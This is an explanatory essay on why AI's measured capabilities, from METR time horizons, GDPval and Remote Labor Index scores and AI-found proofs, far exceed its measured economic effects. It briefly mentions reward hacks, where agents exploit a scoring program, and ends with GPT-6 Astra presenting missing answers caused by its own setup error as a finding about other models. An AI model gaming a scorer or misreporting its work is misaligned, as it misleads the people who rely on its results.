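# How revolutionary is current AI? The gap between what it can do and its measured economic effects

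## What is being judged, and the gap that needs explaining

Artificial intelligence (AI) today mostly means generative AI, computer programs that produce text, software code, images or mathematical arguments on request. Most of them are built on a large language model, a program that has learned from vast amounts of text how to continue a given text. ChatGPT, which the American company OpenAI launched in late 2022, made such programs familiar to the public. Four years later, economists and AI researchers still disagree about how powerful they are. The systems do remarkable things when people test them, but their effects are barely visible in national figures on productivity and employment in the United States, where most of the leading companies are based.

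On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Alpöge found the proof with Claude, Anthropic's model. A computer can check every step, and *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports that two separately written checking programs found no errors in it. AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks using tools such as a browser or a code editor, now finish software tasks that take skilled people a day or more. In May 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, warned on its page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that its test tasks could no longer give reliable measurements above 16 hours of skilled human work. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reports 1.2 billion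 weekly users.

Economists at the Federal Reserve Board, which governs the US central bank, have found only small effects so far. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) conclude that AI has had small, somewhat mixed effects on the labor market and small effects on productivity growth. Timing explains part of the contrast with what AI can do. They did most of their analysis in June 2026, and a proof from November could not have changed output that spring. But METR's warning about 16-hour tasks dates from May, so timing doesn't explain all of the contrast.

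### Three questions in one

"How revolutionary is AI?" runs together at least three questions:

1. What can current systems do?
2. What do they contribute to the economy now?
3. What may their successors do?

The answers can differ widely without contradicting one another, as they do in the Federal Reserve paper. Carollo and colleagues describe models as improving steadily on the available benchmarks (fixed sets of scored tasks that researchers use to compare AI systems). They judge AI's present contribution to productivity to be small, but think AI will probably have "large and persistent productivity effects". Selective quotation could therefore make them look like either sceptics or enthusiasts.

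A system's capability is what it can do under given conditions, whether or not anyone uses it for that. Measurements of capability are easy to mistake for measurements of economic worth. METR's best-known measure, for example, is the time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. A time horizon of eight hours does not show that a system can do a day's work, or more or less anybody's job, even though eight hours is the length of a working day.

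METR rejects the inference, for three reasons. The people whose working times set the scale started each task without knowing the project, as a new hire or a freelancer would, and an employee who knows it gets more done in eight hours. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR expects the horizons for all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. The tasks are also cleaner than most paid work, because each is self-contained and a program can score the result. Agents did worse on messier tasks, and their performance dropped substantially when METR judged their work as a whole instead of by automatic scoring. The eight-hour figure therefore measures capability on one sort of task, not how much of a company's payroll the system could replace or has replaced. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the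 METR paper that introduced the time horizon, acknowledges at the start of its abstract that the real-world meaning of benchmark performance is unclear.

The opposite mistake is to infer capability from economic figures. *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve*, an essay from about 2023 in The Gradient by a journalist and an AI researcher, recommends something close to this. It prefers to define transformative AI by its observed economic impact rather than by a list of tasks drawn up beforehand, because the work that matters may include tasks nobody has thought to list. Productivity growth, it argues, "almost definitionally captures when a new technology efficiently performs useful work". This is a sensible guard against being misled by impressive demonstrations, but as a measure of capability it fails on one of the essay's own examples. Train drivers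 on the London Underground earn close to twice the national median, the essay notes, although the technology to replace them partly or wholly has existed for decades. Their wages reflect how London runs its trains, so they are very poor evidence of what an automatic train can do.

How capable the successors of today's systems become depends heavily on whether AI speeds up its own development, and the evidence on that comes from inside a few companies. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) starts from METR's estimate that Anthropic now makes AI progress about twice as fast as it did historically, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast would not be surprising. It forecasts that in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development, there will likely be AI systems that a company would choose for research over a team of the best human researchers working without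 AI. Outsiders can check little of the reasoning behind METR's estimate. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, and that much of this evidence allowed several plausible readings. Even if the estimate is right, it implies little about the economy at present, because so few people work at these companies that their research could double in pace without a visible change in national productivity.

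### What the economic figures count

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the market value of the final goods and services that a country produces in a given period. When a law firm pays for an AI service, the payment adds nothing to GDP by itself, because the service is an input to legal advice rather than a final product. Inflation-adjusted GDP grows if the firm's clients get more or better advice. A new data center counts as investment, so everything except its imported parts adds to GDP during construction, whether or not anyone later uses it productively. GDP growth during a building boom is therefore a poor guide to what AI contributes through its use.

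For that purpose economists look at productivity, of which there are two common measures. Labor productivity is output per hour worked. Total factor productivity is output relative to labor and capital combined, so that growth from more machines does not count. The usual way to calculate its growth is

growth of total factor productivity ≈ growth of output − (labor's share × growth of hours) − (capital's share × growth of capital),

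where the shares are the portions of income that go to workers and to the owners of capital. Imagine a translation agency that keeps its hours constant, adds 30 percent to its stock of equipment and delivers 12 percent more pages. Its labor productivity has risen by 12 percent. If capital's share is one third, the new equipment accounts for about 10 of those 12 points, and total factor productivity has risen by only about 2 percent. A country that is filling up with data centers can show the same pattern: output per hour goes up because each worker has more equipment behind them, and it takes the second measure to tell whether the country is also getting more out of what it has.

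Most inventions give productivity a small, one-time boost. A few, which economists call general-purpose technologies, add significantly to productivity growth for many years; electricity is the standard example. Carollo and colleagues identify such technologies by their wide diffusion, significant follow-on inventions and continued improvement in the core technology. They think AI appears to have all three marks. Adoption is high and growing, many inventions are being built around the models (coding assistants, search tools, specialized chips), and the models themselves are improving fast. None of these marks requires a current gain in output, so a technology may have all three for years before productivity figures change.

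A similar gap appeared with computers. In July 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." Messer (2026), in *AI is everywhere except in the GDP numbers*, sees the same paradox in AI today and recalls that US productivity growth, long stalled, picked up only after another decade of investment in computers. Messer runs an AI company and has an interest in the comparison. The precedent shows that a technology can be important without showing up in the statistics, but not that the gains from AI are on their way. People still quote Solow's remark because the gains from computers eventually came, and no similar remark is famous for a technology whose gains never came.

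### From a test score to a national statistic

Carollo and colleagues say that measured capabilities are difficult to translate into real-world productivity. An agent that scores well on a benchmark for fixing software bugs is a useful example.

The score measures whether the agent's repairs pass an automatic check. A customer who pays for a repair also wants the code to stay readable and the rest of the program to keep working, so some repairs that pass are worth less than they seem. A programmer who hands repairs to the agent saves time on them but spends part of it writing instructions and reviewing the results, and repairs take up only part of the week. The programmer's firm may still not release its next version any sooner if every release has to wait for a security review. Even if the firm gains, the effect on the national economy may be small, because many other firms barely use AI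 and most people do not work on software. Government statisticians also have to measure the gain. If the firm sells better software at the old price, they must estimate how much better it is, and any improvement they miss is left out of the figures.

Four explanations for the gap between what AI can do and its measured effects place the main loss at different points along this path.

The tests may overstate how good AI systems are at real work, in which case the gap is partly an illusion. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons estimated from benchmark scores with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI in their own work. At a success rate of 80 percent, the estimates are 33 times as long as the horizon inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as the one inside Google. Error in the estimates may explain part of the discrepancy, because they are extrapolated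 from other scores and are not METR's direct measurements, but ratios that large are hard to explain by extrapolation alone.

Or the systems may be as good as they look, but bottlenecks limit output. A bottleneck is a step that AI does not speed up and that therefore holds back the whole process. The Gradient gives the example of an economy that produces only think-pieces and buildings. If AI makes writing a hundred times faster but doesn't speed up construction, the economy may only double in size, because think-pieces can't replace buildings. This assumes that people want the two in fixed proportion and that each takes up half of all working hours at the start. The same output then needs 0.5 + 0.005 of the former hours, so the economy can produce 1/0.505, or about 1.98, times as much. Speeding up writing further would add almost nothing, since even infinitely fast writing would only raise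 the figure to 2.

A third explanation is that use is shallow and adjustment is slow. Carollo and colleagues find that adoption is growing rapidly among consumers and firms, but that most firms use AI lightly or not at all. OpenAI's figure of 1.2 billion weekly users measures only adoption, not intensity of use. Someone who asks for one recipe a week and an engineer who keeps several agents busy all day each count as one user.

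Lastly, the statistics may miss or misattribute the gains. A free answer that saves somebody an evening of searching isn't counted in GDP, because no one paid for it. Misattribution can also make AI's effect look larger than it is. US productivity growth has risen in recent years, but Carollo and colleagues trace the rise mostly to factors that predate the spread of generative AI.

All four explanations can be partly true, and because the losses multiply, none of them has to be very large. Suppose, with invented numbers, that test results suggest a 40 percent rise in output. Real tasks yield half of that, or 20 percent, and bottlenecks halve it again to 10 percent. Only a quarter of the economy uses AI seriously, which leaves 2.5 percent, and statisticians record four fifths of that, or 2 percent. Perfect statistics would raise the result only to 2.5 percent, while serious use throughout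 the economy would raise it to 8 percent.

The losses are hard to separate. A firm that tries an agent and drops it because it struggles with twenty years of untidy records will appear in a survey as a case of shallow use, even though the problem began with a test that contained no such records. It still matters which explanation accounts for most of the gap. If people are merely slow to adopt AI, large gains could still come from existing models. If bottlenecks are the main cause, even much better models will add little until someone speeds up the slow steps. If the statistics leave out gains, people are already enjoying them. And if tests overstate what the systems can do, the small effects that economists find may be roughly what current AI is worth.

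## What tests with checkable answers show

A checkable task is one whose result a person or a program can judge right or wrong quickly and cheaply. Examples include repairing software until it passes automatic tests and writing a proof in a language that a program can check. Deciding which product a company should build next is not checkable. Most of what researchers know about AI capability comes from checkable tasks, because they can run thousands of these tasks without paying an expert to grade each attempt.

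Most of these tests report a percentage score, which stops distinguishing between models once the best ones get close to the maximum. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) shows this with MMLU, a quiz on subjects from history to genetics. OpenAI's GPT-3 scored 43.9 percent on it in 2020. Since 2024 the leading models have all scored between 88 and 93 percent, and they can't legitimately go much higher because about 6.5 percent of the questions contain errors. Researchers then move to a harder benchmark, but nobody can say how much harder it is. METR designed the time horizon to put weak and strong models on a single scale.

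### How METR measures a time horizon

METR hires professionals from the fields its tasks cover, with about five years of experience on average, and times them on the tasks. The length of a task is usually the geometric mean of the successful times, which one very slow attempt distorts less than it would an ordinary mean. One of the 170 tasks in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* is to pick out the shell script from four files, which takes three seconds. Writing a script that converts data from one format to another takes 56 minutes, and speeding up a program that tests trading strategies takes eight hours. The task lengths are based on more than 800 timed attempts and 2,529 hours of human work.

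AI agents then attempt the same tasks. METR runs each agent six times on every task and checks the runs for reward hacks, in which an agent earns points by exploiting the scoring program instead of doing the work.

Agents mostly succeed on short tasks and mostly fail on long ones. METR therefore fits a logistic curve, which is S-shaped and here falls smoothly from 1 to 0 as tasks get longer:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−b × log₂(h / t)))

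Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the agent's 50 percent horizon, and b sets how steeply the probability of success falls each time t doubles. If t equals h, the logarithm is zero and the probability is one half. METR chooses the h and b that best fit the agent's record.

The same curve gives the 80 percent horizon. A probability of 0.8 means odds of 4 to 1, so b × log₂(h / t) has to equal the natural logarithm of 4, about 1.39. If the 50 percent horizon h is 27 hours and the slope b is, for illustration, 0.6, then log₂(h / t) is 1.39 / 0.6, or about 2.3. The task therefore has to be shorter by a factor of 2^2.3, or about 5, which puts the 80 percent horizon at about 5 hours. The models in the 2025 paper showed roughly the same ratio between the two horizons.

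With the same slope, the horizon would be 54 minutes at a 95 percent success rate and 8 minutes at 99 percent. The 8-minute figure is an extrapolation that nobody has measured. METR doesn't publish horizons at 99 percent because it would need many more very short tasks, and a few broken ones could spoil the result. Still, the figure suggests that a firm that cannot tolerate errors may be able to use only a small part of a 27-hour horizon.

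An agent with a 50 percent success rate may still succeed or fail consistently on particular tasks. METR examined how an agent built on GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, did on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours. The agent always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had results that varied from run to run on the rest. Trying again therefore helps less than the percentage suggests. The horizon is based on how long tasks take people, not how long an agent can work unattended, and agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

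### How exact the numbers are

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, and METR estimated its 50 percent horizon at about 12 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra 2026) gives the 95 percent confidence interval as 5.3 to 66 hours. At the pace METR reported in November 2026, one doubling every 3.6 months, that interval covers about 13 months of progress. Cotra, who works at METR, does not take the 12-hour estimate literally.

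The interval is so wide because METR can only set an upper limit for a model if the suite has enough tasks that the model fails, and Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing one task could have moved the estimate, which Becker remembered as about 14 and a half hours, to something like 8 or 20. Longer tasks would help, but METR pays people at least $50 an hour, so timing one person on one 160-hour task costs at least $8,000. Few experienced programmers can take a month off from their jobs to do it.

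The human times are also uncertain, especially for long tasks. In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the suite behind the Opus estimate, 31 of the 228 tasks take eight hours or longer, but METR had measured human times for only five of those, and the other 26 lengths are estimates. In the original paper, people succeeded in 286 of 558 attempts at the longer tasks, and the failed attempts were not used to calculate task lengths. If people who give up would have needed longer than those who finish, the lengths are too short.

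ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with these uncertainties included. Accounting for failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47 percent. A systematic error in the human times as large as the usual spread between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation. An error that multiplies all the human times by the same factor shifts all the horizons together, so it doesn't change their growth rate. One possible bias that remains untested is that METR tended to give the harder tasks to stronger people, which would compress the scale at the long end and could make the doubling time wrong as well.

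The choice of tasks affects the trend more. When METR enlarged its suite from 170 to 228 tasks in January 2026, the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days, for a largely overlapping set of models. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55 percent, while that of one early version of GPT-4 fell by 57 percent. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different distribution of difficulty. A doubling time is therefore always specific to the tasks used to measure it.

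### The November 2026 update

METR has since added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models reach horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks that still have checkable answers. They find that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, which is a tenfold increase in a year, compared with a little more than threefold at the seven-month doubling time in the 2025 paper. On METR's coding and optimization tasks, models usually match or beat the skilled people who tried the same tasks.

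The results are weaker where success depends on judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, describes two such tasks. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

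Models have also improved at evaluation design. METR calls newer ones, such as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, "borderline above the bar," whereas models a year earlier were clearly below it. A design can presumably meet a minimum standard without being one a researcher would want to use. Nobody can convert "borderline" into hours or compute a doubling time from it, and METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish. So it is unclear whether models' judgment is improving more slowly than their coding or just as fast from a lower starting point.

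The way companies train models gives some reason to expect the difference. Much of the recent progress in coding and mathematics comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a problem many times, a program marks each attempt, and training makes attempts like the successful ones more likely. This works well when marking takes seconds and costs almost nothing. If the task is to pick a promising research direction, the result may take a year to arrive and still be open to dispute, so there is very little to train on. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the field, found that progress had accelerated on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. It warned that the speedup may not extend to tasks whose results are harder to verify.

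Checkable answers make a task convenient for both testing and training AI models. Test scores can therefore be accurate but come from the kind of work that models do best. This is a selection effect, a distortion that arises because the tasks researchers measure differ from the ones they leave out. Selection can also make AI look worse. Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, includes only questions that the best models of the time had failed, which biases any comparison with people against the models.

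### Four thousand mathematics problems

Mathematics is the extreme case of a field whose answers can be checked. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model that solve or make progress on 372 problems. Unusually, OpenAI also disclosed how many problems it had given the model, which was about 4,000 according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). Dent's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (2026) reports that most results came from a single prompt to a single agent.

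A single famous proof shows that an AI system can produce such a proof under some conditions, but not how often. Suppose a company tries 1,000 well-known problems with a model that has a 1-in-200 chance of solving each. It can expect five proofs, and the news coverage would look the same if a better model had tried only five problems and solved them all. Readers can't tell the two models apart unless they know how many problems the company tried.

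The model solved or made partial progress on 372 of about 4,000 open problems, or roughly 9 percent. This isn't a clean success rate, because it counts both and OpenAI chose the problems. It also isn't comparable to an exam score, because exam questions have known answers. For problems that mathematicians had not yet solved, 9 percent from mostly single prompts is remarkable. Still, the model will probably fail on any particular open problem a mathematician brings to it.

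The failed attempts also add to the computing cost of each result. OpenAI estimates that each result took as much computing as about three hours of ChatGPT Pro, its premium service, according to *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors* (Chen, 2026). If the failed attempts took equally long, the 4,000 problems used 12,000 hours, or about 32 hours for each of the 372 results. That is about ten times OpenAI's estimate, but still far less than the millions of dollars' worth of computing that OpenAI used earlier to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid motion with a million-dollar prize.

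The value of a 9 percent success rate depends on how easily the successes can be found. A proof-checking program can reject a faulty proof with almost no effort, provided that the proof is written as code the program can read. About 45 percent of OpenAI's papers came with such code, according to the Xena Project, which promotes computer-checked mathematics. OpenAI warned that the results without it may contain errors, and Retraction Watch reported that the company withdrew three manuscripts the next day over a sign error. Those three, out of 722, were found within a day, so they are a poor guide to how many contain mistakes. If a law firm's AI system wrote a sound brief 9 percent of the time, a lawyer would have to read about eleven briefs, on average, to find a good one, and would save time by writing the brief instead.

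Mathematicians have taken up AI quickly. By late November 2026, about half of new mathematics papers disclosed AI contributions, according to Quanta Magazine. This figure measures adoption and is weak evidence of capability, because the AI may have supplied a paper's central idea or only tidied up a minor step.

### A scale without a unit

Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no existing measure, including the one in METR's graph, can show how much more capable the models have become. One extra degree Celsius is the same increase in temperature anywhere on the scale, but one extra mark on a test isn't a fixed increase in ability. Someone who gets 6 out of 10 in a maths test is probably better at maths than someone who gets 4, but not 50 percent better.

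Lewis tries treating hours, which look like a proper unit, as a direct measure of capability. Opus 4.5 had a 50 percent horizon of 293 minutes, and its successor, Opus 4.6, had a horizon of 719 minutes. If capability were proportional to the horizon, this step would be larger than all the progress from the beginning of computing up to Opus 4.5, which hardly anybody believes. On the 80 percent horizon, the step is only about 40 percent as large as all earlier progress, which is less absurd but still odd.

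The raw results look undramatic. Lewis finds that a model's horizon doubles with about every additional 6 percent of METR's tasks it completes, so steady gains in score appear as exponential growth in hours. The suggested explanation is that the time a person needs grows exponentially as a task gets harder for them. Most adults can recall 7 times 8 at once but would need weeks with the textbooks to answer one question from a doctoral exam in mathematics. If so, the steep curve partly reflects how human working time increases with difficulty, and the models' own progress could just as well be linear.

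The time a task takes people is an uneven guide to how hard it is for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that each doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty. Among tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly any harder for AI. Getting from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than getting from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

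Under Fithian's conversion, measuring horizons in hours understates how much progress has sped up. By Lee's figures, horizons took 21 months to grow from 4 minutes in March 2023 to 40 minutes in December 2024, mostly across Fithian's easy stretch. They then took only 14 months to grow from 40 minutes to 12 hours, across a harder stretch.

Lewis suspects the opposite. The easiest quarter of METR's tasks consists mainly of one-step questions, which may separate strong models from weak ones less sharply than the longer tasks do. Steady progress would then look slow at first and faster once models had moved on to the longer tasks. The fitted curve has a strange property that is consistent with this suspicion. Changing all of Opus 4.6's failures on the short tasks to passes lowers its horizon by about a quarter, because the short tasks no longer flatten the curve, so it drops more steeply and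 crosses the 50 percent line earlier. On either account, the current pace on METR's longer tasks is fast, and the dispute is only about how it compares with earlier years.

Economists can interpret these hours more simply, as wages. A 27-hour task costs 27 hours of wages if the person who does it resembles the people METR timed. But on a small set of tasks from METR's own software projects, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. At those ratios, a task that takes a contractor 27 hours would take a maintainer 1.5 to 5.4 hours, so a company that already employs the maintainer would save only that much time by automating it. Lewis also considers money as perhaps the least bad measure of capability.

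### Objections to the graph, and METR's replies

Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes how researchers, engineers and businesspeople pass around screenshots of the graph, often to suggest that AI may soon replace a large share of knowledge workers. METR rejects that reading, for the reasons given earlier, and disagrees with its critics on narrower points.

Some object that a 50 percent success rate is too low to mean much. METR replies that horizons at 80 percent are shorter but show a very similar trend, and that it expects the same at higher reliability. Others doubt that the trend is exponential. METR found that an exponential curve fits the data up to March 2025 much better than a linear or hyperbolic one, and it sees no evidence of the slowdown that an S-shaped curve would require. These are good answers about how horizons grow, but they don't address Lewis's objection, because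 even a curve that fits the hours perfectly doesn't show how much capability an hour represents.

The most consequential objection is that METR's tasks are too tidy. METR accepts that this affects how long agents' time horizons are, but has found no sign that it affects how fast they grow. It rated its longer tasks on 16 features that make real work messy, such as limited resources or a changing environment, and agents improved at a similar rate on the messier and the tidier ones. If that holds for real work too, messiness merely delays progress. Naam found that extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as those on real work at OpenAI. That gap equals about five doublings, so at the current pace real work would be 18 months behind.

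Naam denies that the delay is constant. From June to October 2026, the horizon on OpenAI's internal tasks grew far more slowly than extrapolations of METR's trend predict, and the gap widened. This is better evidence about work than METR's messiness ratings, because OpenAI's researchers had set the tasks for their own purposes and not for a test, but it covers only four months at one company. Some tasks in real research may also be impossible, whereas METR made sure that a person had completed every task in its original suite at least once. Naam lists this objection among the replies to the essay. If a quarter of the tasks at a workplace cannot be done as described, no agent can reach 80 percent there, however capable. In its 2025 paper, METR found little evidence of slower progress on more realistic tasks but could not rule it out for the full range of software engineers' work.

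### Growth too large to be an artefact

The known errors are large, but they are too small to explain the growth in the best horizon, from about one hour in March 2025 to 27 hours now. Even if the old figure was too low and the new one too high, each by ErnestScribbler's factor of 2.3, the horizon would still have grown fivefold in 20 months, and that combination of errors is unlikely. As Lewis accepts, the ranking of the models is also much more reliable than the measured gaps between them, so a model that scores higher is probably better at the kind of work the test is based on.

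Some of these results are also valuable in themselves. A correct proof of an open problem gives mathematicians what they wanted, at least as far as the truth of the theorem goes. The tests show that current AI systems can finish difficult technical jobs, including some that take a skilled person more than a day, if someone has described the job completely and can easily check the result. The systems succeed often enough to be useful, but they fail too often for anyone to skip the check. Much paid work is not completely described and is hard to check.

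## Performance on paid work and everyday tasks

Two benchmarks released in autumn 2025 take their tasks from paid work and use human judges. Their initial results seemed to contradict each other. On OpenAI's GDPval, the best model did at least as well as an experienced professional on almost half of the tasks. On the Remote Labor Index, built by the nonprofit Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, the best agent completed one project in forty.

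### GDPval

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes a set of 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations. The researchers started with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5 percent of US GDP and chose the mostly computer-based occupations in each with the highest total earnings. Professionals with an average of 14 years of experience wrote the tasks from their own work and supplied finished versions. In one task, an account manager at a medical equipment maker prepares a price quote for a prospective client. In another, a supervisor at a private investigation firm turns two field reports into a report on an insurance claim. The average task takes a professional about seven hours.

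The published scores come from 220 of these tasks. A professional from the relevant occupation sees the request and two unlabeled pieces of work, one by an expert and one by a model, and picks the better one or calls a tie. The comparison is not perfectly blind, because models have recognizable styles and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. Human graders agreed with one another only 71 percent of the time, so a single verdict depends a good deal on the grader.

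Claude Opus 4.1 did best in 2025, winning or tying on 47.6 percent of the tasks. By February 2026 the top score was 74 percent, from OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro, according to *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026). Work that loses can still be useful. When other experts reviewed tasks that GPT-5 had lost, about 29 percent of their ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", and in most of the others the work was usable or even better than the human version. About 3 percent of all the ratings were "catastrophic", a category that includes insulting a customer and giving a wrong diagnosis.

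Patwardhan and colleagues also estimated how much time a model could save. In one of their cases, an expert lets the model try once, reviews the result and does the whole task by hand if it isn't good enough:

expected time = M + R + (1 − w) × H

An expert can have a model attempt a task, review the result, and do the task by hand if the result is not good enough. Doing the task by hand took an average of 404 minutes, and reviewing the model's result took 109. GPT-5 needed about 4.5 minutes, and 39 percent of its results were good enough, so the expected time is 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or about 360 minutes. GPT-5 worked 90 times as fast as the expert, but using it would make the expert only 1.12 times as fast. With the older GPT-4o, which succeeded on 12.5 percent of tasks, the expert would have been slower than without AI.

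If w rises to 74 percent and nothing else changes, the speedup is about 1.85. Even a model that never failed would only make the expert about 3.6 times as fast, because the review would still take 109 minutes. These figures are probably too low, since people can repair a weak draft instead of starting again, and they learn to review faster. But the formula also leaves out the harm from a catastrophic mistake that the reviewer misses.

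### The Remote Labor Index

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) collects 240 projects, most of them from freelancers on Upwork. Each project consists of a brief, the input files and the professional's finished version. One brief is for a 60-second animated advertisement for a tree-care company, set to a supplied voiceover. Another is for an arrangement of "Singing in the Rain" for specified instruments. The projects took a median of 11.5 hours and cost a median of $200. The averages are higher, at 28.9 hours and $633, because a few projects were very large.

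For each project, three evaluators compare the agent's work with the professional's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work as what they commissioned. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5 percent. It completed about six projects, worth $1,720 out of a possible $143,991. A non-expert could spot many of the failures. Nearly 18 percent of the agents' submissions had corrupted files, and 36 percent were incomplete. Some videos ran for 8 seconds when the client had asked for 8 minutes.

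By July 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had scored 15.8 percent on the Remote Labor Index, or about 38 of its 240 projects, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 8.3 percent and GPT-5.5 6.3 percent. Import AI (2026), a newsletter, gave 16.1 percent for Fable 5, the figure first published. That figure covered only 218 projects because the US government restricted access to the model before the evaluators had finished, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. Scale Labs' leaderboard, *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, gives no confidence interval, but with 240 projects chance alone could move the score by four or five points either way. The leaderboard lists no score for newer models such as Claude Fable 5.2.

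Part of the rise came from better test conditions. Brand and Burnham report that the original tests had a one-hour limit and little of the relevant software. The agents of July 2026 had up to 24 hours, a full desktop with more than 30 professional applications and a second agent to critique their work. These conditions can't explain the whole rise, though. Claude Opus 4.5 scored only about 4 percent after the evaluators had extended the time limit and added software. Fable 5 scored almost twice as high as Opus 4.8 in the same July setup, although Fable 5 had a larger computing budget.

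### Why the scores were so far apart

Project length can't be the main reason the July models scored low on the Remote Labor Index, because they did no worse on its long projects than on its short ones. Its average project does take a person four times as long as the average GDPval task, and on GDPval, models won most often on tasks of under two hours and less often as tasks got longer.

Missing context can't explain the gap between what AI can do and its measured economic effects either. Both benchmarks supply everything the worker needs, which most employees don't get, so they are easier than ordinary office work. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut the instructions to 42 percent of their length, leaving out details such as where in the files to find the data, GPT-5 did worse. Another benchmark, APEX-Agents, sets tasks from banking, consulting and law and mixes the relevant documents with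 unrelated ones. Its best score was 30 percent in February 2026, and Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* now lists Claude Sonnet 5.5 at 75.5 percent. Mercor revised the benchmark in between, so the scores aren't strictly comparable, but having to find the right documents is clearly less of an obstacle than it was.

GDPval's scoring can be stricter or more lenient than the client's rule. If a GDPval grader finds both versions usable but prefers the human one, the model loses, whereas a client could accept the same work even if it is slightly less polished than the professional's. GDPval can be more lenient when the work has a single serious defect. A grader might prefer a lively report with one wrong figure to an accurate but dull one, but no client would accept a floor plan that doesn't match the building. Brand and Burnham point out that little is known about whether GDPval's graders judged as paying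 customers would or went by appearances.

File formats explain more. GDPval tasks mostly end in text, spreadsheets or slides, which language models handle well. The Remote Labor Index leans towards video, 3D models, architecture and audio, partly because it excludes work that evaluators couldn't easily inspect on a web page, such as the server side of a website. The few successes of 2025 fit this explanation. They included written reports, code for interactive charts, logos and simple audio editing, but hardly any projects that required an agent to operate design software and look critically at the result.

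An agent that scores 15.8 percent can still save time if its failures are easy to recognize. Evaluators in the original study needed an average of 11.4 minutes per project. Suppose a freelancer lets Fable 5 attempt an 11.5-hour project first and spends 11.4 minutes checking the result. On average, the agent saves 15.8 percent of 690 minutes, or 109 minutes. Subtracting the checking time leaves a net saving of about 98 minutes, or 14 percent. By the earlier formula, GPT-5 saved GDPval's experts only 11 percent of their time, although it succeeded more than twice as often, because each review took so long.

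The real gain would be smaller, because the evaluators could compare the agent's work with a professional's finished version, which a freelancer wouldn't have. The agent also costs money to run. The Center for AI Safety allowed Fable 5 up to $150 of computing per project, while 14 percent of the median price of $200 is only $28. An attempt that costs more than $28 would lose money even though it saved time.

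It is hard to tell whether any of this is changing the freelance market. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, finds that demand is shifting and that AI-related projects have larger budgets and more hours, but such projects may be bigger to begin with.

### The jagged frontier

An AI system can excel at one task and fail at another that looks similar to a person. The boundary between what a system can and can't do is called the jagged frontier because it doesn't follow people's sense of what is easy. According to the Center for AI Safety, current models can't transcribe music, which a skilled professional does quickly, but they can finish in minutes some coding and digital art tasks that would take a person hours.

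Epoch AI's staff tested models on their own work and found that Claude Fable 5.1 can usually produce an acceptable basic chart on the first try, a step Epoch has now partly automated (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). But when they gave the same model many examples of Epoch's style and asked for a graphic, it included too much information for the graphic to be readable. Unlike the basic chart, the graphic required the model to decide what to leave out.

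The best models in that test, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 percent of the requirements Epoch would set for an employee. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra scored 98 percent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult math problems. At Epoch, Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their output limit so low that 22 percent of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as a key finding about the models' abilities. A junior researcher could make the same mistake, but one who can also solve research-level math problems probably wouldn't.

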